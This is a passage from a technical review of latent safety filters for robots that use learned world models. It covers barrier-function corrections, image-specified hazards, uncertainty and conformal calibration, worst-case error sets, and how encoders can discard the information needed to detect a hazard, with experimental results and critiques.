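| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The policy trained with the penalty alone toppled a block in 18 of 50 attempts. It had learned to lift the green block even when doing so knocked over a red one. The researchers had already tried a range of penalty weights, so a heavier penalty might not have helped. The latent filter reduced the number of attempts with a toppled block to 10. SQRL's results depended heavily on its risk limit. Halving the limit prevented three more accidents but left the task unfinished in 35 attempts.

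These results favour the filter, but it still let the arm topple a block in one attempt out of five, probably because the world model sometimes predicted the wrong consequences. The comparison also covers two limits for SQRL but only one threshold for the latent filter, so it doesn't show how sensitive the latent filter is to that threshold. The two approaches can also be combined, and the best result came from a policy with a penalty and a filter on top.

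The safety value can warn of a failure before the classifier reports it. In one recorded 28-step sequence from this task, the arm bumped the red blocks halfway through. The safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier reported a failure only at the end, when they had fallen all the way over.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to its fallback can keep the sweets in the bag by never letting the arm lift it. The task policy proposes a lift, the fallback holds the bag down, and the task policy proposes the same lift again. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, address this by using the safety value as a control barrier function, so that the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. Their LatentCBF accepts an action only if

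$$Q(z,a) - \delta \ \ge\ \kappa\,\big(V(z) - \delta\big)$$

where $Q(z,a)$ estimates the safety value after action $a$, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $V$ is now 0.65, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\kappa$ is 0.85, the action must leave a value of at least 0.56. A switching filter would accept anything above 0.05. LatentCBF therefore intervenes earlier, as barrier functions generally do, and it uses the fallback's action only if it finds no acceptable alternative.

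The original safety value turned out to be poorly suited to choosing corrections. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to give nearly the same high margin to every safe state, with an abrupt drop at the edge of failure. The safety value inherits this pattern. Far from the edge, it rates all actions as equally safe, so the filter can't use it to identify which correction would help.

To smooth out the cliff, the researchers penalised steep changes in the margin between safe and failed examples. The margin then falls gradually as a failure approaches, without extra labels. In a simulated driving test, its largest single-step jump shrank by 86%. They also proved that, under certain conditions, $V$ can be at most a fixed factor steeper than the margin, so a smooth margin keeps $V$ smooth. The proof requires $\gamma L < 1$, where $L$ is the growth factor from the earlier table of prediction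 errors. At the highest value in that table, 1.2, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.83.

The other problem was the training data. The network had learned $V$ almost entirely from the fallback's behavior, which might never include grasping the bag. At run time, it had to evaluate the task policy's actions, which were rare in its training data. The researchers therefore used the task policy to generate half of the imagined training data.

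In the driving test, LatentCBF changed the steering by 45% less on average than a switching filter with the same smoothed value, and neither had a collision in 100 runs. But the smoothing had made the switching filter change the steering more. LatentCBF changed the steering by about 27% less than a switching filter with the original value, though that filter was safe in only 97% of runs.

The results with the Skittles bag are more persuasive. The arm made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions, using a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps:

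| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill. With the switching filter, the robot stalled in the trials where it would have spilled, and it completed the task no more often than with no filter. LatentCBF raised the number of safe lifts from 23 to 48 out of 60 by steering the arm towards a safer grasp.

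All of LatentCBF's 12 stalls came from the starting position where the policy was split between several grasps. The filter's corrections there sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle. A filter can remove dangerous options, but the task policy still has to complete the task from the resulting position.

The robot acts every 67 milliseconds, so the corrections also have to be fast. Predicting the result of each candidate action with the world model took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates, and 50 candidates used up the graphics processor's memory. Nakamura and colleagues instead had $Q$ score each action directly, which let them compare 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds.

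### Changing the rule while the robot works

Each filter described so far learns to prevent one kind of failure, so a new rule requires training a new safety value. In a home, the rules change too often to retrain the filter each time. A robot clearing a table may need to keep crumbs away from a laptop in the morning and sweep them towards the same spot in the evening.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid, which the encoder turns into a latent $z_c$. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the current latent and $z_c$, so it falls as the scene comes to resemble the image. During training, AnySafe treats randomly chosen images from the world model's data as forbidden outcomes and learns a safety value $V(z; z_c)$ that works for any of them. The switching rule stays the same.

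Raw latents are a poor measure of similarity because two scenes can look alike in ways unrelated to the danger. AnySafe therefore adds a small network that learns from labeled positions which differences matter. In a version of the driving test, this network reduced the share of unsafe states that AnySafe classified as safe from 48% to 8.2%. The share was 4.1% for a filter dedicated to a single obstacle, so AnySafe's flexibility came with some loss of accuracy. Its fallback still avoided the obstacle about as often (92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the dedicated filter).

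AnySafe uses conformal calibration to set the threshold $\delta$, which determines how similar to the picture is too similar. The calibration uses pairs of images that people have labeled as showing the same failure. Suppose there are 99 such pairs and the user accepts missing 10% of failures. The method ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th. Under the method's statistical assumptions, at least 90% of new failures of the same kind will then be inside the failure set. This guarantee covers only recognising a failure from its similarity to the picture. It doesn't cover $V$, so the filter isn't guaranteed to override in time.

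The threshold controlled how much distance the simulated car kept. Calibrating it for failure zones with radii of 30, 40 and 50 cm produced average closest approaches of 38, 48 and 57 cm, without retraining.

The researchers tested AnySafe on a real Franka arm that swept chocolates on a table with a brush, while a picture showed where the chocolates must not end up. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed the chocolates close to the forbidden area. With AnySafe on, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. Three ordinary latent filters, each trained for a different part of the table, did worse because the forbidden area often matched none of those parts. When the picture showed a spot between two of them, only AnySafe detected the danger.

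However, the picture has to resemble something in the world model's training data. A user could forbid chocolates on a new part of the table if the recordings included chocolates there, but a photograph of a broken glass would be of little use if none of the recordings showed one.

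## What happens to the filter when the world model is wrong?

A latent safety filter uses the world model both to learn its safety values and to check each proposed action, so one error can affect both. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a mug stays upright after a hard jerk. During training, the filter then learns a high safety value for jerking mugs. When the task policy later proposes a jerk, the model again predicts an upright mug, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The filter allows the jerk, or takes over too late to keep the mug from tipping.

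*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The car has to avoid two areas, but the training data includes recordings of it entering only one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into the other area, it predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot elsewhere on the map. A filter trained on these predictions learns to treat entering that area as safe.

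No training set can cover every situation, so researchers have looked for a signal the filter can use to detect when the model's predictions are unreliable.

### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues use ensemble disagreement as the signal. Their method, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent. Each network outputs a probability distribution, because some outcomes stay uncertain however much data there is. UNISafe subtracts that ordinary randomness from the total:

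$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all $K$ networks predict the same wide range of landing spots for a falling block, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If one network predicts a narrow range of spots on the left and another predicts a narrow range on the right, $u$ is large.

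UNISafe then changes the failure margin $\ell(z)$ to

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. When the disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, the margin turns negative and the state counts as a failure, just as a spill would. The filter learns its safety values from this new margin, so it also avoids actions that would make it impossible for the robot to stay in familiar situations.

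The filter's accuracy depends heavily on $\epsilon$. In one test with the simulated car, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter detected from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states the filter rejected from 7% to 15%.

UNISafe sets $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration, the ranking method that AnySafe used with pairs of pictures. The scores come from recordings not used in training, and the user chooses what share of new recordings may cause a false alarm. The method works because a new recording from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 99 calibration recordings there are 100 places, so the new one has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score. This requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new recordings doesn't change the probability of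 the data.

Successive moments in one recording are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore give each whole trajectory a single score, a chosen quantile of its disagreement values. The resulting guarantee only limits false alarms on trajectories like those in the training data. It doesn't ensure that the filter recognises unfamiliar ones, since there are no recordings of unknown hazards to calibrate on.

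In simulation, UNISafe reduced failures but left more attempts unfinished. An arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41% of the time on its own, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode the policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the original filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. A version of UNISafe that didn't subtract ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recordings of a real arm knocking over a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter.

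The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, for instance when imagined rollouts drift back to familiar latents, as Berger and colleagues observed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

### Adjusting the threshold after every step

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the filter using errors in its own safety estimates. ACoFi records the estimated safety value of an action before the robot takes it, then uses the next camera image to calculate an updated estimate from the state the robot actually reached. If the first estimate was 0.5 and the update is 0.3, the first was 0.2 too high. ACoFi adds an allowance for such errors to the filter's threshold, so after a series of overestimates the task policy's next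 action needs a higher safety value to pass.

Ordinary calibration would fix the allowance before the robot starts, but the errors may grow when conditions change. ACoFi instead uses adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the allowance after every step. The user chooses a target rate $\alpha$ for errors that exceed the allowance. The method then updates a working rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

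where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The next allowance is the $(1-\alpha_{t+1})$ quantile of the errors so far.

Take $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, and start with $\alpha_t = 0.2$, so that the allowance is at the 80th percentile of past errors. If the latest error exceeds it, the working rate becomes

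$$0.2 + 0.05\,(0.2 - 1) = 0.16$$

and the allowance rises to the 84th percentile. If the error stays within the allowance, the rate becomes $0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.21$ and the allowance falls to the 79th percentile. One excessive error therefore cancels the effect of four acceptable ones, which keeps the long-run share of excessive errors near one in five. Five excessive errors in a row bring the working rate down to zero. The allowance then becomes infinite, and ACoFi switches to the fallback whatever the task policy proposes.

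The long-run rate holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee because it limits how often the estimates are too optimistic but doesn't rule out an unsafe action at any particular moment.

In two simulations, ACoFi led to fewer unsafe steps than a fixed threshold. When a car's speed and steering varied at random, the average number of unsafe steps per run fell from 3.4 with the fixed threshold to 2.4 with ACoFi, out of about 600. In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, the average fell from 140 to between 20 and 54 out of 1,000, depending on $\alpha$. But in the harder task, the task policy reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with an average of 5.9 without one.

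These figures count a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low. The paper's tables don't count collisions, so if the safety value is wrong, the score is wrong too.

### Assuming the worst within the observed error

When Khan and Šiljak made their simulated floor slippery, the gap between the predicted and the observed next state was the measurement that responded. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, build a filter on that gap. After each step, they compare the latent $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the latent $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera image:

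$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert_2$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns the errors so far into a radius $q$. The filter treats every latent within that distance of its next prediction as a possible outcome, and uses the lowest safety value among them:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2 \,\le\, q} V(z)$$

Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.4, so the filter accepts the action. Within a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0.1, so the fallback takes over. The prediction is the same in both cases, but larger recent errors have increased the radius in the second.

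The radius needs an upper limit because a very large one would include latents that correspond to no possible scene. Cao and Bansal set the limit by conformal calibration on whole trajectories. At the start of a run, the filter has no errors to go by, so it uses this maximum radius and is at its most cautious.

The filter searches for the lowest value in small gradient steps. On the graphics processor used in the tests, it needed about 40 milliseconds per action, compared with 17 or 18 for the rival methods. The researchers' robot acts 15 times a second, so the filter has 67 milliseconds for each action. The radius can grow only after a prediction goes wrong, so the method offers little protection if the first bad prediction causes the accident.

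### A slippery patch, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal tested all three signals on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 recordings of ordinary driving and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The original latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car hit an obstacle.

UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement across the floor showed no noticeable difference between the slippery patch and the rest. ACoFi's error score was zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because the updated safety estimates were no lower than the original ones. Both estimates came from a value network trained on ordinary driving, so they could agree and still be wrong.

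The gap between predicted and observed latents rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. Cao and Bansal's filter widened its radius, and the fallback steered the car away in time. This test shows how the other signals can fail but not how often they do, since Cao and Bansal designed the patch to make them fail and give no failure rates for it.

The next test used a simulated arm that had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,286 failed. The model still made mistakes under ordinary conditions, and in one run the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Cao and Bansal's filter intervened earlier in the same situation. When they decoded its worst-case latent into an image, the image showed the vase toppling. Over many runs under ordinary conditions,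 their filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested and completed the task about as often as the others.

The researchers then made the predictions worse on purpose. They changed the time each predicted step represented from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or gave the model camera images that were two or four steps old. Their filter completed the task most often under these changes and failed far less often than the original filter and ACoFi.

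UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under the shifts, but it often stalled. Its disagreement signal repeatedly crossed the threshold, and the fallback took over each time, until the arm reached unfamiliar positions from which it couldn't recover. The signal was too sensitive in this test, although it wasn't sensitive enough in the car test. Cao and Bansal suspect that an ensemble disagrees more often about an arm touching objects than about a car on a flat floor.

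Their own filter also left more attempts unfinished under the shifts, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an override. They defend this by arguing that failures are irreversible, whereas an unfinished attempt does no damage. But by the same argument, UNISafe is the better choice in this test, at least for an owner who cares more about the vase than about shelving the globe. The comparison also used one threshold for all the filters, although the best setting may differ between them.

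The hardware test involved a Franka arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed anywhere else. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. They then replayed recorded movements with each of four filters, using 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, or 480 runs in all. For the failed recordings, they counted how many throws each filter rescued:

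- With movements like those in the training data, all four filters rescued a significant number of throws.
- When the recording jerked the tomato suddenly out of the dustpan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many throws, UNISafe because its ensemble disagreed about the unfamiliar movement.
- When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, all the rivals did much worse. The best of them made 50% fewer rescues than Cao and Bansal's filter.

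Old images are hard for an ensemble to detect because each one looks ordinary and the predictors can agree on what comes next. But the prediction error stayed high throughout the delayed runs and rose further as the dustpan tilted.

Each condition had only 20 failed recordings, so 50% fewer rescues means a difference of at most ten rescues. The replays also couldn't test for UNISafe's main weakness, the cycle of overrides in which the robot got stuck in the simulation, because a recording continues whatever the filter does.

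### How much the guarantee allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the filter's radius. For a run of $T$ steps, their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

$$\text{share of steps outside the radius} \ \le\ \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

The first term is the target rate of the adaptive method. The second, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$, is the share of steps in a calibrated trajectory that may exceed the maximum radius. The last term allows for the time the method needs to adapt, and it shrinks as the run gets longer.

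In the simulation with the vase, the settings were $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$. A run of 100 steps, or about ten seconds, gives

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.85}{5} = 0.47$$

So the theorem allows the true latent to fall outside the filter's error set on up to 47% of steps, with probability at least 95%. The tomato experiment used looser calibration, with $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ both at 0.25, because there were only 30 trajectories to calibrate on:

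| Length of run | Vase (probability at least 95%) | Tomato (probability at least 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | no limit | no limit |
| 100 steps | 47% | 62% |
| 1,000 steps | 32% | 47% |
| Very long | 30% | 45% |

These shares are upper bounds, and the actual ones may have been much lower. Still, the theorem gives no protection in a short run. Even in a long run, all the steps outside the radius could occur in the second before the vase falls.

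The theorem also limits prediction errors but doesn't limit accidents. A large error can be harmless, as when the model gets the background wrong. Even when the error is small and the true latent lies well inside the radius, the learned safety value for that latent can be too high. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

Their proof also needs new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The filter can break this condition, because its overrides cause movements that the calibration data may not contain. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of a change in movement size, using 192 recorded steps of real Franka arms picking, pushing and folding. They compared the predictions of a DINO-based world model with what happened next, and calibrated error sets to contain 90% of outcomes in a sample of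 mostly small movements. In a new sample of mostly large movements, the sets contained only 55%. The world model and the physics were the same in both samples, but the model made larger errors on larger movements.

Mittal and Gupta restored the coverage to about 91% by weighting the calibration examples. A movement that is 20 times as common in use as in calibration counts 20 times. A simple classifier can learn the weights by telling the two sets of movements apart, without knowing their outcomes. Weighting made the threshold less precise, because the 500 calibration examples then gave only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. The correction also works only if the same action in the same state still has the same effects, so it would not help if the floor became slippery. The researchers created the change of policy artificially, by resampling old recordings instead of running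 a new policy on the arm.

### Planning for the error in advance

A filter that responds only after errors appear may act too late, so other researchers build in caution before the robot moves. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, does this while training the filter. One network looks for the safest action while another changes the world model's predictions to make the outcome as bad as is plausible. The safety value then reflects the worst plausible outcome at every imagined step.

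In a simulation where random disturbances kept shifting a car's position, LUCID had a failure rate of 2.1%, compared with 21.8% for a filter trained on the model's normal predictions. On a real Franka arm, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

Seo and Bajcsy warn that two latents can be close together even though the robot could never get from one scene to the other. Cao and Bansal's filter measures plain distance, so it may refuse a safe action because of a nearby latent that the robot could never reach. LUCID instead limits how far the altered prediction can depart from the model's own probability distribution, and excludes latents unlike any in the training data. It calibrates both limits on held-out recordings and fixes them before the robot starts. The limits can therefore account for variation in the recordings, such as more or less oil, but LUCID can't widen them when something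 new happens.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for prediction errors in the planner itself. Its method, SLS², uses calibration data to bound how far a one-step prediction can be from the observed latent. When it plans several steps ahead, it calculates a "tube" around the planned path, wide enough to hold every latent that errors of that size could lead to. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube stays clear of failures and within the region that the calibration data covers. It also plans how the robot will correct deviations, which keeps the tube from growing too quickly.

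Their theorem states that the robot's latent stays inside the tube for the whole planned path with probability at least $1-\delta$. To achieve this, they allow each of the $T$ steps an error probability of $\delta/T$. For a ten-step plan and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 1% per step. This is closer to a safety guarantee than a limit on average error would be, because even a single step outside the tube counts as an error. The theorem still depends on exchangeability, on a linear approximation of the dynamics near the planned path, and on a classifier that recognises failures.

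Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with 35 start and goal positions per task. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain angles, a gripper had to keep a cube low, and two arms had to lift a rope over a bump. The percentages give the share of runs that broke no rule:

| Method | Joint angles | Cube height | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without the tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
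| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The second row is the most informative because its planner is SLS² without the allowance for prediction errors. That planner chose paths that were safe according to the model but often unsafe in the simulator. SLS² completed the rope task safely in 89% of runs, so it didn't stay safe simply by keeping the arms still.

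The latent filter's poor results are harder to interpret. It did worse than no filter on the rope task, which suggests that this version had learned a bad safety value. Nath and colleagues trained it themselves on their own world model, and the same type of filter had worked well with the bag of Skittles.

The guarantee also warrants caution. The researchers set the permitted error probability for the rope at 0.4. If that applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube, so the perfect score is partly due to the task or to a tube wider than necessary. They describe the calibration data as held out, but also write that it comes from the same expert recordings as the training data. If the two overlap, the measured errors will be too small.

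Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, which allows two or three actions a second at best. That may be enough for moving a rope slowly, but not for catching a slipping mug. Nath and colleagues moved a real rope with two KUKA arms, but they used the basic planner, without the tube or the safety constraints.

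## Can the filter see the hazard, and how many safe actions must it refuse?

The remedies in the previous section all check for prediction errors or allow for them. A safety filter can also fail when the world model predicts perfectly, because the encoder may have left out whatever makes an action dangerous. Suppose a table with a glass near its edge and an empty table produce the same latent. The filter must then make the same decision about a sweep of the arm in both cases, so it either lets the arm knock the glass off or blocks a harmless movement.

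*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a world model can predict accurately while leaving out the information needed to detect a hazard. Its example is a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track 4 metres long. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Without friction, the cart's position doesn't affect the pole, so leaving it out doesn't make the model's predictions less accurate. In two runs, the pole started in the same state but the cart started in a different one. The latents and prediction errors were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

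They also prove that in such a case no check on the latents and actions can detect the danger, including ensemble disagreement and the gap between predicted and observed latents. The harm is limited if the missing quantity settles by itself, because engineers can then add a margin for its worst value. But a cart can keep rolling, so no margin would be large enough.

### What training leaves out

*AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that training an encoder for prediction rewards it for keeping predictable information, whether or not that information matters for control. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that for some simple linear systems, an encoder can reach the lowest possible training loss while discarding every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a motion in which a small deviation keeps growing, such as the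 tilt of a balanced pole. The encoder keeps only the motions that die out by themselves. These are easy to predict, and they vary enough to satisfy the loss term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent.

When Toso and colleagues trained such a model on images of a cart and pole, a simple feedback controller based on it never kept the pole up in ten trials. A planner that searched over imagined actions, as V-JEPA 2's does, succeeded every time with the same model, so the latent had not lost the tilt completely. The feedback controller also succeeded every time after they added a network trained to infer the robot's actions from the latents before and after them. The added network encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can change, but not about an obstacle that the robot can't move.

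Other training methods lose different information. *Predictive Closure* (2026) describes a world model of the game Pong that kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. Training an encoder to reproduce images does not solve this problem. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) notes that a loss that counts all pixels equally barely increases when the encoder neglects a small object. A glass that covers 10 by 10 pixels makes up 0.15% of a 256-by-256 image.

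Prediction error is a poor guide to which encoders have this problem. *Latent Safety Filters* compares 30 pairs of encoders trained on the cart and pole. One encoder in each pair also had to make the cart's position recoverable from its latent. The paper scores safety as 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end, and estimates how far it could fall between states with nearly the same latent. The median drop was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for those that kept the position, but the encoders that kept the position had slightly higher prediction error on average.

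### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Sometimes the camera never records the hazard, so the encoder can't represent it. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The task policy kept the pan still, and the safety filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. An ordinary colour camera can show that wax has melted, but not how hot it is.

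With a filter that used only colour images, the arm lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. The world model had wrongly learned that lifting the pan would lead to failure. A simulated version of the task shows how this can happen. A vehicle on a hot plate looked burnt only after it had driven off, so the fallback policy learned to stay on the plate, where the damage never became visible.

Kim and colleagues addressed this by using an infrared camera during training only. The encoder still received colour images, but the model had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With the resulting filter, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The colour images contained no extra information, but the model also keeps a memory of recent images and actions, and it had learned from the infrared recordings how heat builds up. It still couldn't identify exactly when the wax was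 about to overheat, so the filter often intervened earlier than necessary.

Another of their tests involved pouring from an opaque bottle, so the camera couldn't show whether it held any rice. They calibrated two filters to accept at most 12% of the action chunks that would cause a spill. The camera-only filter had to refuse any chunk with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter that also used a touch sensor refused only at 24% or more. Both had the same limit on missed spills, so the missing information made the camera-only filter more cautious.

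### Counting unavoidable refusals

Mootz and Akhavian later worked with another colleague on a way to estimate, from the latent, how many safe actions a cautious filter has to refuse. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, start with recorded actions, each labeled as safe or as a hazard according to its outcome. They group actions with similar latents and similar motor commands into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard:

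$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards.

To avoid accepting any hazard in the data, a filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$. Refusing a cell means refusing all $a_j$ safe actions in it, and the sum of $a_j$ over these cells is the numerator of the formula. The lowest share of safe actions the filter can refuse is therefore $D_0$, which it reaches by refusing only these cells.

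Here is an invented example with 100 safe actions and 10 hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Verdict if no miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | refuse |
| C | 20 | 9 | refuse |

The overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%. If the user tolerates one miss in ten hazards, the filter can accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe actions. A better encoder could avoid that miss at the same 20% refusal rate by recording what distinguishes the one dangerous action in cell B from the safe ones, which would put that action in its own cell.

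The overlap also depends on cell size. If each cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero for every encoder, so encoders can be compared meaningfully only at the same cell size. A trained classifier uses the exact latent, so it can separate a safe action from a hazardous one in the same cell unless the two actions and their latents are identical.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits in a different place in each episode. It is visible in the camera images but doesn't appear in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Each action is five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall before the last push ends or while braking afterward.

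The designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The first trains a classifier on the planner's own latent and leaves the world model unchanged.
- The second adds the labels to the world model's training, so that the planner's encoder has a reason to keep what safety depends on.
- The third trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels alone and runs it beside the unchanged world model.

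The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept 2% of hazards. They measured refusals on recordings of random actions, then ran the same planner with each filter:

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
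| Trained jointly | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder did best overall. Its filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two did, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. With the other two filters, the ball got stuck in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

The separate encoder also had the most wall contacts, in about 9 of 150 episodes, compared with one or two for the planner's latent and none for the joint design. The difference may be partly because a stopped ball can't hit anything. Still, an owner who cared only about collisions would choose the joint design, even though it reached fewer than half as many goals.

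Keeping the block in the latent doesn't fully explain the result, because a reference filter given the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of the safe actions, more than the separate encoder's filter did. The separate encoder's latent was probably also easier for a small classifier to use. The filter on the planner's latent refused 30% of the safe actions, close to the reference filter's rate, but the planner reached 39% of its goals with that filter and 74% with the reference filter. Evidently, it matters which actions a filter refuses as well as how many.

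At a permitted miss rate of 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions, while the one on the separate latent refused 28%. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4%, so a better encoder helps most when the user permits few misses.

It is less clear why adding labels to the world model's training helped so little when requiring the cart's position to be recoverable helped so much. The cart's encoder received the true state instead of images, and its extra training signal was a heavily weighted exact position instead of a yes-or-no label. So a heavier weight might have improved the joint design in the maze.

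Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, provide some support for training an encoder on safety. Across four simulated environments, adjusting the vision network while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance over leaving it frozen. However, the world model had learned to predict the old latents and no longer worked with the new ones, so the filter had to score each action directly instead of predicting its result.

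The maze study covers one simulated environment and one world model, and the first two designs had only one training run each. Its 2% guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, but a planner proposes different ones.

### A good average can hide a bad case

In the recorded data, the filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of hazards, which met its overall target. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that only the block caused, while the separate encoder's filter accepted 2.9% of those.

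Mootz and colleagues confirmed the reason with 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position made the action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The planner's latent was almost identical for the two scenes, so its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the separate latent was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. The planner's encoder was trained to predict the next latent and to make the robot's actions recoverable, as Toso and colleagues recommend. No push can move the block, which is probably why that training didn't preserve the block's position.

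A low overall miss rate can hide a failure like this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block and the other 900 involve only walls. A filter that misses 15 of the block hazards and 3 of the wall hazards has an overall miss rate of just 1.8%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that an average guarantee allows this because good results for one group can offset bad results for another. For a home robot, the group with bad results might be hazards involving a small child.

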